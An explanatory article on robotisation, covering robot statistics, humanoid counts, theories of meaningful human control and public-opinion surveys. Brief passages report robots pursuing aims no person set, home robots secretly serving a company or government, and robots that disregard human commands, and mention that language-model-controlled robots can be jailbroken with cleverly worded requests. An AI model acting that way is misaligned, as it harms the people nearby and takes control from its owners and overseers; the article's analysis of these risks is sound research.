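# Large-scale robotisation: the fear of losing control over industrial and domestic machines, and how they are governed

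## What robotisation is and how far it has gone

Robotisation is the spread of programmable machines that physically perform tasks that people used to do. It started in car factories in the 1960s and has since reached warehouses, hospitals, streets and private homes. Many people fear that humans will lose control over these machines, a fear as old as the word "robot". *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) traces the word to a 1920 play about a robot rebellion by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from a Czech term for forced labour. People now also worry about injuries, machines that nobody can stop in time, lost jobs, and governance lag, which is the delay between a change in how people use machines and an effective public response.

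Broadly, a robot is any programmable machine that moves or handles things, such as the low cart that carries shelves around a warehouse. The statistics use narrower terms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's own association, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot in its *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), which is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one independent direction of movement, so an industrial robot is usually a jointed arm, like the one that sprays paint onto car bodies. Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment, at work or at home. Domestic robots are the service robots people buy for the home, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

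A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human form that usually walks on two legs. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) shows one sorting parcels in Guangzhou. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine of any shape, such as a driverless taxi.

Autonomy is how far a machine chooses its own actions without a person instructing it at that moment. A robot lawnmower that turns away from a flower bed has a little autonomy. Under remote operation, a person elsewhere drives the machine or takes over when it is stuck, as when someone in a distant office steers a delivery robot off a kerb. A passer-by cannot tell the two apart, and people often confuse them in humanoids. The IFR says in its September 2026 release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, that most current humanoid applications are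 specialised and often need a human at the controls. DCNews, a Romanian news site, reports a warning from the consultancy Arthur D. Little that many humanoid demonstrations are fakes, either AI-generated or heavily staged, and that the genuine ones often rely on prerecorded sequences or remote operators.

Automation is broader than robotisation and covers any arrangement that gets a task done without a person doing it. A dishwasher is automation, but it does one job and its owner cannot reprogram it for another. A payroll program is also automation, though it moves nothing. A chatbot is AI that exists only as software. The difference between a chatbot and a robot matters for control because a chatbot's wrong answer does physical harm only if a person or another system acts on it, while a robot arm's wrong movement can injure someone directly, and an injury can't be undone by restoring a backup.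 The boundary between the two is becoming less clear. Rachman and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models now show an astonishing ability to run robots, and a model that does so becomes embodied AI without any change to its software.

### Fixed programs, sensors and learned models

A robot arm that moves bottles from a conveyor to a crate can run on a fixed program. A technician gives the controller a list of positions, speeds and gripper commands, often by moving the arm through the task by hand, and the controller replays the list. If a bottle stands three centimetres too far to the left, the gripper misses it, and will do so every time. Anyone who reads the list can tell where the arm will be at any second, but not what else will be there. The arm follows the same path even if a person's shoulder is in the way.

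A sensor-guided machine adjusts its movements to what it measures, following rules that an engineer wrote. For example, a camera locates a bottle, and a formula turns the location into a correction to the machine's path. Other rules handle foreseeable problems, so the machine tries again if the gripper detects no weight and halts if something interrupts a light beam. The movements vary only within limits that the engineer set, and a tester can check the program's branches one at a time. Surprises come from bad measurements, such as when the camera software mistakes a reflection for a bottle, and from situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

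A robot with a learned model can pick up a bottle without anyone having written a rule for it. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and give it examples of the task, such as recordings of people guiding an arm or attempts in a simulator. A training procedure changes the values until the network's outputs resemble the successful examples. In use, the network takes in camera images, sometimes with a spoken instruction, and produces motor commands. All About Industries, a trade publication, summarises the IFR's account of this as a step away from pure rule-based logic, with robots that learn tasks partly from simulated data. Such an arm may handle a cup that appeared in none of its examples, while an arm running a fixed program would need a technician.

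The disadvantage is that the network's behaviour is harder to predict. Whatever rule it follows exists only as a mass of numbers, and an engineer can inspect every one of them without finding out what the arm will do when the bottle is wet, transparent or in a child's hand. The Robot Report, another trade publication, reports the IFR's point that people often describe such models as "black boxes", whose results even their developers may be unable to explain. Testing helps less than it does with written rules, because there is no list of branches to work through. A developer who has watched ten thousand good picks knows a fair amount about similar situations and much less about others. Mistakes are also harder to fix than in a written rule, because retraining the network to correct one may change its behaviour elsewhere.

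A learned machine can be harder to predict without being random, or even unreliable on average. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Cutting that to one a day would take 99.99%. A manufacturer can estimate such a rate quite well and still not know which of tomorrow's movements will go wrong, or how badly. This difficulty in predicting individual mistakes is what matters for control.

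The IFR says in its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex and more necessary. As an association of robot suppliers, it has little reason to exaggerate this, so its view deserves some weight, though it is a general judgment, not a measurement of how much harder testing becomes. Many machines combine learned and programmed methods. A warehouse arm may recognise objects with a learned model but move by a fixed routine and stay within a programmed speed limit, in which case only the recognition is hard to predict.

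### How many robots there are

The standard count of industrial robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which says it collects data from nearly all suppliers worldwide, directly or through national robotics associations. The federation represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers, and its president, Jane Heffner, is also a global vice president at Teradyne Robotics (Popa, 2026, *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%*). An interest in the industry's growth is more likely to bias forecasts and descriptions than a count of deliveries, so the counts that follow are more reliable than the outlook.

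About 5.08 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. This figure applies the 9% rise reported in the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), which rounds the total to 5 million, to the 4,663,773 robots given for 2024 in the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The stock is an estimate, while the figures for installations rest more directly on suppliers' reports. About 603,000 robots were installed in 2025, up 11%. Since the stock grew by only about 420,000, the IFR's figures imply that around 180,000 older robots went out of use.

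China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. That was almost 60,000 more than its previous record, set the year before, while the world total rose by about 61,000. China therefore accounted for nearly all of the year's growth, and installations in the rest of the world as a whole barely changed. The United States installed almost 38,500, up 12%, and overtook Japan, where installations fell 19%. Installations in the European Union fell 11% to 60,500, with declines in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The EU's total stock of robots has nevertheless grown from 390,000 in 2015 to 712,000, according to DCNews. The IFR expects worldwide installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

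Industrial robots are still few relative to workers in most places. Manufacturing has an average of 152 per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66, according to the IFR's November 2026 figure. South Korea has the highest density at 1,066, about one for every nine, followed by Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469.

For robots outside factories, the IFR counts sales but has no comparable figure for the number in use. Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, including 117,500 for moving goods in transport and logistics. Consumer robot sales rose 37% to almost 34.2 million, more than fifty for every industrial robot installed that year. In 2024, robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer sales, and the IFR registered only 536 robots for care at home, according to its *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025).

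A 37% rise to 34.2 million implies consumer sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the 2025 edition put them at 20.1 million. The figures differ because the IFR's service-robot numbers come from a sample of suppliers (238 in the latest edition) that changes every year. The federation does not scale the numbers up to the whole industry, and it strongly discourages comparison between editions. The 34.2 million is therefore better read as a minimum than as a total, and the 37% as growth among the firms that answered.

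### Counting humanoids

Humanoid robots draw most of the attention and are the hardest to count. The IFR published its first figure for them in 2026. Market research firms had already published higher figures for the same year, which TechNode (2026), Gizmochina (2026) and CGTN (2026) reported. Forecasts for 2026 vary even more widely, and appear in articles such as The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* and NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030*.

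| Humanoids | Year and area | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 2025, world | IFR | sales for industrial and professional use, full-size models only |
| about 13,000 | 2025, world | Omdia, in TechNode | shipments |
| about 16,000 | 2025, world | Counterpoint, in Gizmochina | installations |
| about 18,000 | 2025, world | IDC, in CGTN | shipments, including entertainment and research |
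| about 50,000 | 2026, China (forecast) | Morgan Stanley, in NDTV | sales to customers; no prototypes, research or in-house machines |
| about 60,000 | 2026, world (forecast) | Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic | shipments |
| about 82,000 | 2026, world (forecast) | Yano Research, in Rachman and colleagues | shipments |
| 90,000 | 2026, world (forecast) | Bank of America, in The Straits Times | shipments |
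| over 100,000 | 2026, China (official expectation) | industry ministry, in Zhang | production |

Much of the gap for 2025 probably comes from what each count leaves out. The IFR counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres, which excludes the entry-level class described in Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), with heights of 120 to 140 centimetres and prices of 8,000 to 10,000 dollars. The IFR also leaves out consumer and military machines, and says its 7,000 are intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. IDC included those uses and found that entertainment and commercial performances took the largest share of shipments, followed by research and education. However, the IFR does not require legs, only a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people.

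Even the strict count is less strict than it looks. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data for AI models. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "beyond research", unless the IFR classifies robots by the seller's intended purpose rather than the buyer's actual use. The requirement of autonomous operation is just as hard to reconcile with the federation's own remark about human operators.

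The Chinese figure is high partly because it counts output, which includes robots in storage, prototypes and machines the maker keeps for its own tests. These may never reach a customer. Wei Wei, the ministry official who gave the figure in October 2026, also said that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June, but it is unclear whether he meant the half-year or everything built so far. If he meant the half-year, Chinese factories made about twice as many humanoids as the 19,100 that Smart Analytics Global counted as shipped worldwide in those months. If he meant the running total, the number agrees fairly well with the shipment counts of some 2,500 in 2024, 13,000 to 18,000 in 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026, but output would have to multiply in the second half to reach 100,000. The ministry also promotes the industry, so its expectation is partly a target.

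The researchers also disagree about past figures. Smart Analytics Global credits the Chinese maker Unitree with about 5,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint Research credits it with more than 7,000. Forecasts have been less accurate, and the recorded misses are mostly too low. Omdia's own count for 2025 had already passed the level forecast in its *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024). Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 for China and has since raised it twice. Berg Insight's projection of 16,000 worldwide for 2026, reported by I-Connect007, is below what Smart Analytics Global had counted by June. Future forecasts may not continue to be too low. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, had shelved a stock listing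 and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of listings by humanoid companies.

These totals don't show how many machines run on general AI models. The IFR's summary tables sort industrial robots by country, application and industry, and the market researchers sort humanoids by maker and type of buyer. A robot's body is also a poor guide to how it is controlled, since a humanoid may dance through a prerecorded routine while a plain arm runs on a learned model. Rachman and colleagues judge that most robots in use are still older, single-purpose industrial machines, and that the more versatile AI machines remain glitchy. The humanoid counts are compatible with that judgement, since the roughly 40,000 shipped from 2024 to mid-2026 equal less than 1% of the industrial stock, but learned models also run an unknown number of arms, carts and vehicles.

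It is also unclear what work the newer machines do. TechNode (2026) reported that Smart Analytics Global estimated industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. "Commercial" could cover both shop greeters and machines on production lines. China's ministry lists more than 300 priority settings for testing and deployment, including household services, but does not give the number of robots in each. Carmakers were among the first to try humanoids on real production work, and Bieller described their pilots as having "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

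## What it means to control a machine, and to lose control of it

Controlling a machine takes more than predicting it, since someone may be able to forecast every movement of a robot arm but be unable to change any of them. Control can be divided into four abilities: knowing what the machine is doing, directing it, stopping it, and doing without it. Knowing requires accurate information in time to use it. Directing can range from steering with a joystick to choosing only a destination. Stopping means bringing the machine to a safe state, in which it harms nobody. People can do without a machine if they can get the task done another way, or leave it undone, with consequences they can accept.

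People often have some of these abilities and lack others. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and may be able to make the car pull over, but does not know why it just changed lanes. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can pick it up and use a broom instead, but may not know where its camera's pictures go. An engineer at a waterworks may see the state of every pump on a screen and be able to halt any of them, but the town could not last two days without them. A worker beside a robot arm may have only a stop button, which helps only if the worker reaches it in time. A supervisor watching many fast machines may also be unable to step in soon enough.

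It also matters who has these abilities. The company that owns the arm can read and rewrite its program or replace the arm, but the worker can do none of this. Whether humans have lost control therefore depends on which humans and which ability are meant.

### Five losses of control

People use "losing control" for at least five different things:

1. The operator cannot direct or stop the machine. A delivery robot loses its radio link and keeps rolling towards a road.
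2. Control passes to another party. The machine responds perfectly well, but to an intruder, or to a manufacturer that changes its software overnight.
3. Workers lose their say over how machines are used. The employer can direct and stop everything, while the people on the floor cannot influence the pace, the tasks or the decision to bring the machines in.
4. A society can no longer withdraw its machines. Anyone can switch off a single one, but nobody can afford to switch off all of them, because the staff, tools and skills for the old way of working have gone.
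5. Machines pursue aims that no person set. Faulty training or a badly written goal produces a machine that steers towards a result nobody asked for. "Pursue" implies no wish on the machine's part, only that its behaviour keeps adjusting until the result comes about.

A robot whose brakes fail may roll into a road without pursuing any aim. A robot with an aim that nobody set may still stop at the press of a button, provided that someone notices the problem. When an intruder takes over a robot, the owner loses control of it. Workers can lose their say while the lawful owner keeps control of the machines, through a change in contracts, staffing or bargaining power. These two losses are easy to confuse because other people hold the power in both.

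A remedy for one kind of loss of control often does nothing for another. An emergency stop won't give a warehouse worker a say in the pace of work, and a union agreement won't keep out a hacker. Accident statistics don't show whether a society could withdraw its machines. Losing that ability, the fourth kind of loss, can result from decisions that each increased somebody's control. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand describe a "paradox of control", in which people use technology to master their surroundings and so create risks they can hardly control.

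### Risks sorted by harm

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort the risks of embodied AI by the kind of harm they do: physical, informational, economic or social. These four classes overlap with the five losses but do not match them one to one.

| Class of risk | Risks in the class | Losses of control that may be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | deliberate harm, accidents | operator cannot direct or stop; control passes to another party; aims that no person set |
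| Informational | privacy violations, misinformation | control passes to another party |
| Economic | lost jobs, inequality, concentration of power | workers lose their say; society cannot withdraw its machines |
| Social | bias, unclear liability, lack of transparency and trust, unhealthy attachment, transformation of society | society cannot withdraw its machines; several risks match no loss |

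The physical class covers the most varied cases. Some robots take instructions through a language model, and researchers have shown that attackers can jailbreak them, that is, get past the model's safety limits, for instance with a cleverly worded request. Control then passes to the attacker. Perlo and colleagues' examples of accidents include a swarm of robots that gets stuck and runs people over while trying to free itself. This comes close to robots pursuing an aim that no person set, since somebody wanted them to keep moving but nobody wanted them to run people over to do it. In another example, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. This is only a mistake, and the robot's owner may still have all four abilities.

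The informational class includes a home robot that does its chores properly but also serves someone else, perhaps by passing what its cameras record to a company or a government, or by repeating its developer's talking points. Among the economic risks, Perlo and colleagues expect employers who rely less on human labour to respond less to workers' needs, and customers to become dependent on the owners of the machines. Job losses don't always mean a loss of control, since a workforce might vote to hand a filthy job to a robot. Workers might also keep every job but lose control because software dictates how they do it. The social class includes the loss of abilities that people delegate, as when drivers who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way. If enough people lose such abilities, a society can no longer withdraw its machines.

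Perlo and colleagues also rated how well policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cover each risk for classic robots, autonomous vehicles and software agents. For all three technologies, they found at least partial coverage of deliberate harm and accidents, but a significant lack of coverage of every economic risk. If their judgement is right, existing rules do least to address workers' loss of say and society's inability to withdraw its machines.

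Unclear liability falls under none of the five losses of control, because it concerns who must answer for a machine, not who can move or stop it. The best-known philosophical account of human control over machines covers both questions.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed with the principle, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so engineers could not design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

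The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza set two requirements for people to be responsible for their own actions: the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in trouble outside but can't make himself leave the house fails the first requirement. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements from a single mind to an arrangement of people and machines.

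Their first condition, tracking, is that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They took the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Similarly, a machine that has behaved well so far meets the condition only if it would have behaved differently had the facts, or people's reasons, been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It did so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had some, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The condition does not demand perfection, and systems that work with probabilities can meet it if people set a reasonable threshold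 for the purpose.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody has bad intentions, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person meets both requirements. The condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards.

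Engineers usually use "control" in the sense of classic control theory, which looks at the causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with an approach that looks at whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. On this second view, a person can control a machine without standing next to it, and standing next to it is not enough if all the person can do is press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

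The theory does not cover everything people fear. Neither condition concerns whether people can do without a machine, so a society might have all its machines under meaningful human control and still be unable to withdraw them. The theory also does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, whether an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and they accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant.

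### A robot arm

The relevant reasons for the bottle-packing arm with the fixed program include the company's wish to fill crates and everyone's interest in not being hit. On its own, the arm fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to anyone in its path. If the company puts a fence around it, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens, the fence, gate and arm together pass, because the arm would stop if a person came in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for this kind of solution, which changes the machine's surroundings instead of making the machine cleverer. Their example is a separate lane for vehicles that cannot safely share the road with pedestrians and cyclists.

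Tracing could still fail. Suppose the engineer who installed the arm knows that it cannot detect people, but thinks the floor manager decides who goes near it. The manager accepts that this is her job, but believes the arm has sensors. They are in the same position as the programmers and commanders, and naming the manager as the responsible person would not help. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and argues that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person needs suitable training and a technical means of acting on the responsibility. For the manager, that means learning what the arm cannot sense and having the authority to halt production.

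A learned model could replace the program and stop the arm when its camera detects a person. It might go a year without missing anyone. But if all the workers in its training images wore orange vests, it may have learned to stop for the vests, much as the classifier learned to look for snow. In that case, it would not stop for a visitor in a grey coat. To check the tracking condition, somebody has to test cases that don't come up in ordinary work.

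### Four hard cases

A lift has no driver, but it does well on both conditions if it is decently maintained. Its doors reopen if someone's arm is in the way, it does not move when overloaded, and an engineer or inspector understands it and expects to answer for it. Putting a person at the controls would add little. Some people still cannot do without the lift, such as those on the thirtieth floor or in wheelchairs. Few people fear this dependence, which suggests that dependence alone does not explain why people worry about machines.

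The second case is an arm that injures a worker while running exactly as programmed. The company had complete control in the engineer's sense, but the arm fails the tracking condition if the worker's presence made no difference to what it did. But a manager may have known the danger and removed the fence to save time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. By that logic the arm would also be under control, and the manager would be to blame.

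This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants "under control" to mean "safe". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an argument that could avoid it, which holds that to be under control, a machine must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not merely the reasons they do act on. The manager's haste would then not count. This makes the concept more useful to the injured worker, but it also means that nobody can say whether a machine is under control without first deciding what its users ought to do.

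Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, offer a different diagnosis, which distinguishes operators from "enablers", such as designers, safety officers and regulators, who make the operation possible. In their own imagined factory, a worker is hurt because the enablers failed to put safety measures in place, so the operators are excused and the blame passes to the enablers. They add that the enablers are at fault even before anyone gets hurt, because they have a duty to keep the risk acceptable.

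Third, a company employee might drive a home robot from an office while it loads the dishwasher. This would satisfy a rule that only required a human in control, because the employee controls the robot at every moment. But the householder may not know who is watching through the camera. She can unplug the robot and wash the dishes herself, but while it runs she can direct it only by asking. Someone else has control, which she never had. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the general point that a system can track the nearest person's reasons perfectly and fail to track those of people further away. Here the robot responds perfectly to the driver's reasons, but the family's wish for privacy affects it only as far as the driver and the company's rules allow.

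Finally, in a warehouse, carts bring the shelves and software tells each worker what to pick, in what order and how fast. The machines are under control, since the managers can set the targets, read the results and switch the system off. The workers can do none of this, so they have lost their say over how they work, and their only way to avoid the system may be to resign. The system can track their reasons only if it has some input for them, such as a way to report a sore back.

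Even a system with such inputs would face the problem in Kozlovski's title, which is that reasons do not always favour one option. If two workers have equally good claims to the lighter route, the software will still give it to one of them, using a rule that goes beyond the reasons anyone gave. The workers or the managers could choose that rule. If neither group does, a programmer may have done so without realising it.

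### Whether reliability is enough

Watson, a lecturer in robotic systems at the University of Manchester, argues in *Killer robots, free will and the illusion of control* that this concern with control is misplaced. People already give up control whenever they get into a taxi, a plane or a bus, he argues, and feel comfortable only because another human appears to be in charge. Watson considers machines more reliable and accountable than people, and suggests that society should give up control and let them work. If a machine would cause fewer injuries than a person, it is hard to explain to those hurt only because a person was in charge why that was the right choice.

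Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a more careful version of this view, in which a machine has a "control gap" exactly when it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. They don't accept that making fewer mistakes than people is enough, because the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines. But on their account, a machine that met the right standard would have no control gap.

Manual control has little value in itself, and few people miss it in lifts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses robot swarms in disaster response, accepts that machines may outperform human judgement. Under its version of meaningful human control, the swarm does the searching and mapping, while people decide questions such as whom to rescue first and how much danger the rescuers should accept. It calls for human intervention only where that is feasible.

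Reliability can't settle those questions because it measures how often a system succeeds at a goal that somebody has to choose. Two warehouse systems could each meet their targets 99.99% of the time, with one maximising parcels per hour and the other keeping the pace below the level at which workers start to hurt themselves. Their reliability gives no reason to prefer either. Somebody still has to choose the goal in Watson's examples too, as when a taxi passenger gives up the steering but decides the destination.

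Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could fairly reply that the faster system has a control gap because it poses an unacceptable risk. But this reply depends on someone having decided what risk is acceptable, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks leave largely to regulators. It also works less well for a system that hurts nobody but leaves the workers without a say. The two could count the workers' lack of a say as a moral risk too, but then they would no longer be measuring reliability.

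The reply to Watson supports human control over a machine's purpose and the boundaries within which it works, but doesn't show that a person should be able to override each movement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that human control doesn't make the purpose a good one. A manager who sets a punishing pace has the warehouse under control, but the workers object to the pace and to who got to set it.

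## What people fear about robots, and how it has been measured

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) already contains most of the fears that researchers now measure. As Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues recount in *Responsible Humanoids* (2026), a group of businessmen build a factory to make artificial people, hoping they will work better than humans and free them from toil. The factory has a near monopoly, governments take an interest in using robots as soldiers, and countries want national robots instead of universal ones. Eventually the robots rebel, kill their makers and destroy civilisation. Until that rebellion, when the robots act on aims that no person set, the trouble comes from the people who own them and decide what to use them for.

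The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel who abandons the being he made and dies in a feud with it. In Asimov's stories, the public fears that robots will replace or dominate people, even though a built-in law forbids every robot to harm a human. People are most suspicious of the robots that look most human. They are mostly wrong about the robots but have some reason to distrust the manufacturers, who try to calm them, sometimes by hiding the truth because they expect the public to misunderstand it.

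It is hard to say whether such fiction causes the fear or reflects it. The fear of losing work to machines is older than robot stories. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed automation, were breaking machines about a century before Čapek wrote his play. Stories are a likelier source of the fear of a robot uprising, because nobody has ever experienced one. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, say that films such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix* clearly affect attitudes to robots, but their own experiment did not test this. A test would have to compare people who had seen such films with people who had not, and rule out that the two groups already differed.

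When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought about AI, the most common answer was chatbots, and only about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction. Lemaignan and colleagues argue that companies' stories about robots, media coverage and public perception reinforce one another and inflate expectations of humanoids. A worker who believes that humanoids will do everything people can do has a reason to worry about her job, whether or not science fiction has influenced her.

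### What Europeans told interviewers

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Interviewers began by describing a robot as "a machine which can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance or instruction". Their examples were a helper on the factory floor, a robot cleaner and a machine for search and rescue. People therefore had useful machines in mind when they answered, which probably made their answers more favourable.

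Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% of respondents in 2012 and 89% in 2014 agreed that robots need careful management. In both years 70% agreed that robots steal people's jobs, but 76% in 2012 and 72% in 2014 also called robots a good thing for society. At least 67% of respondents in 2012 must have agreed both that robots need careful management and that they are good for society, because the two figures add up to 167%. Wanting careful management is therefore not a sign of hostility to robots. The statement is also easy to agree with, because it does not specify who should manage robots or what that would cost.

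In *Are robots becoming unpopular*, Gnambs and Appel combined the three surveys, which covered 80,396 people in 27 countries. They scored attitudes from 0 to 9 using three answers: a person's general view of robots, whether robots are good for society, and whether robots are necessary for hard or dangerous jobs. The average fell from 6.2 in 2012 to 6.0 in 2014 and 5.8 in 2017. People were still more positive than negative, and the fall was small by Gnambs and Appel's own standard. Interviewers also asked how comfortable people would feel with robots in particular situations, from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable).

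| Situation | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assists you at work | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| A robot provides services and companionship to elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| A robot performs a medical operation on you | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| You travel in a driverless car | not asked | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Comfort with robots at work fell by almost a point, nearly all of it after 2014, but work remained the setting where people accepted robots most readily. Comfort with robot surgery and driverless cars rose slightly. Gnambs and Appel had expected attitudes to worsen as robots came closer, because people notice a technology's benefits when it is distant and its drawbacks when it is near. This could explain the fall at work, but comfort with driverless cars rose even though they were coming closer too. Each survey interviewed different people, so the figures show changes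 in the population, not in individuals.

Gnambs and Appel also expected blue-collar workers to be more negative, because automation puts their work at the greatest risk. They were only slightly more negative. Men were more positive than women, and that gap was more than twice as large. Nationality explained only about 5% of the variation in the general score, although Danes averaged 6.8 and Greeks 5.0.

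Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) covers automation and AI at work, so differences between its answers and the earlier ones could reflect the change of subject as well as any change of opinion.

### Homes, shops and care

Polls about robots at home give very different results depending on the question. In an older Brookings Institution survey of 2,021 adult internet users, reported in Gizmodo's *Most Americans Remain Unwilling to Let a Robot Into Their Home Yet*, 20% were interested in a cleaning robot and 68% were not. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* put interest in a robot for household tasks at 38%. Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025) reports that 65% of more than 1,000 consumers surveyed by the consultancy Altman Solon were interested in owning an advanced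 home robot. The surveys also differ in date and sample, so the rise from 20% to 65% does not show a trend.

Interest is also a poor measure of fear, because people can turn down a robot over its price. In Altman Solon's *Humanoid home robotics survey*, 68% of respondents would not pay more than $5,000, while the maker of one humanoid, the Figure 03, was aiming for a price of $20,000. When asked about comfort, half the respondents felt comfortable with advanced humanoids at home and half had reservations. Their main concerns were physical danger and intimidation, ahead of broader ethical questions, and they preferred softer humanoids to tall, imposing ones.

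Comparisons within a single survey are safer because the same people answered the same kind of question. In YouGov's poll, 93% wanted a robot's help with cleaning floors and 87% with washing dishes, but only 55% with looking after elderly people or children. These are probably percentages of the people who were interested in having a robot, since only 38% of the public were. If so, almost half of those interested did not want a robot's help with care.

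People also seem less comfortable with robots that work in view of customers. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a poll by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and YouGov in which most Americans were comfortable with robots in grocery stock rooms and loading docks, but only 39% were comfortable with them at a self-checkout area. Respondents also expected robots to start taking people's jobs within five years, though not their own. The article doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, so these results are less certain than the Eurobarometer figures.

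*Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* reports a survey in which participants rated how far specific robot functions threatened values such as human autonomy, privacy and safety, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). No function had a median rating above 3 for any value. The functions rated most threatening were triage, in which a robot measures vital signs and may decide who is treated first, and refusing people entry to a building, for example because they have a fever. In both cases the robot decides something about a person, which could matter more to people than the fact that it is a machine.

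The answer options also affect the result. In a poll of the UK and the US, published by Quirk's in *Trusting the Machine*, people could report "mixed feelings" about "autonomous human-shaped robots" in hospitals. Many scales lack such an option, and Stapels and Eyssel point out that a person torn between hope and fear may then tick the same middle box as someone who doesn't care. When they asked 163 German students to list their thoughts about having a social robot at home, the students gave on average about three positive thoughts and three and a half negative ones. A public that appears neutral may therefore hold strong views in both directions.

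### Experiments with robots that can disobey

A survey can show that people are uneasy about robots, but not whether a robot's autonomy causes the unease. In an experiment reported in *Can we control it*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots were not autonomous and could only follow commands.

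The researchers then measured perceived "realistic" threats to jobs, resources and safety, and perceived "identity" threats to what makes humans distinct. They also measured support for robotics research, and used the Negative Attitudes Towards Robots scale to measure attitudes to robots. According to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (2024), the items on this scale that showed a difference were about social and emotional dealings with robots, such as feeling nervous or uneasy.

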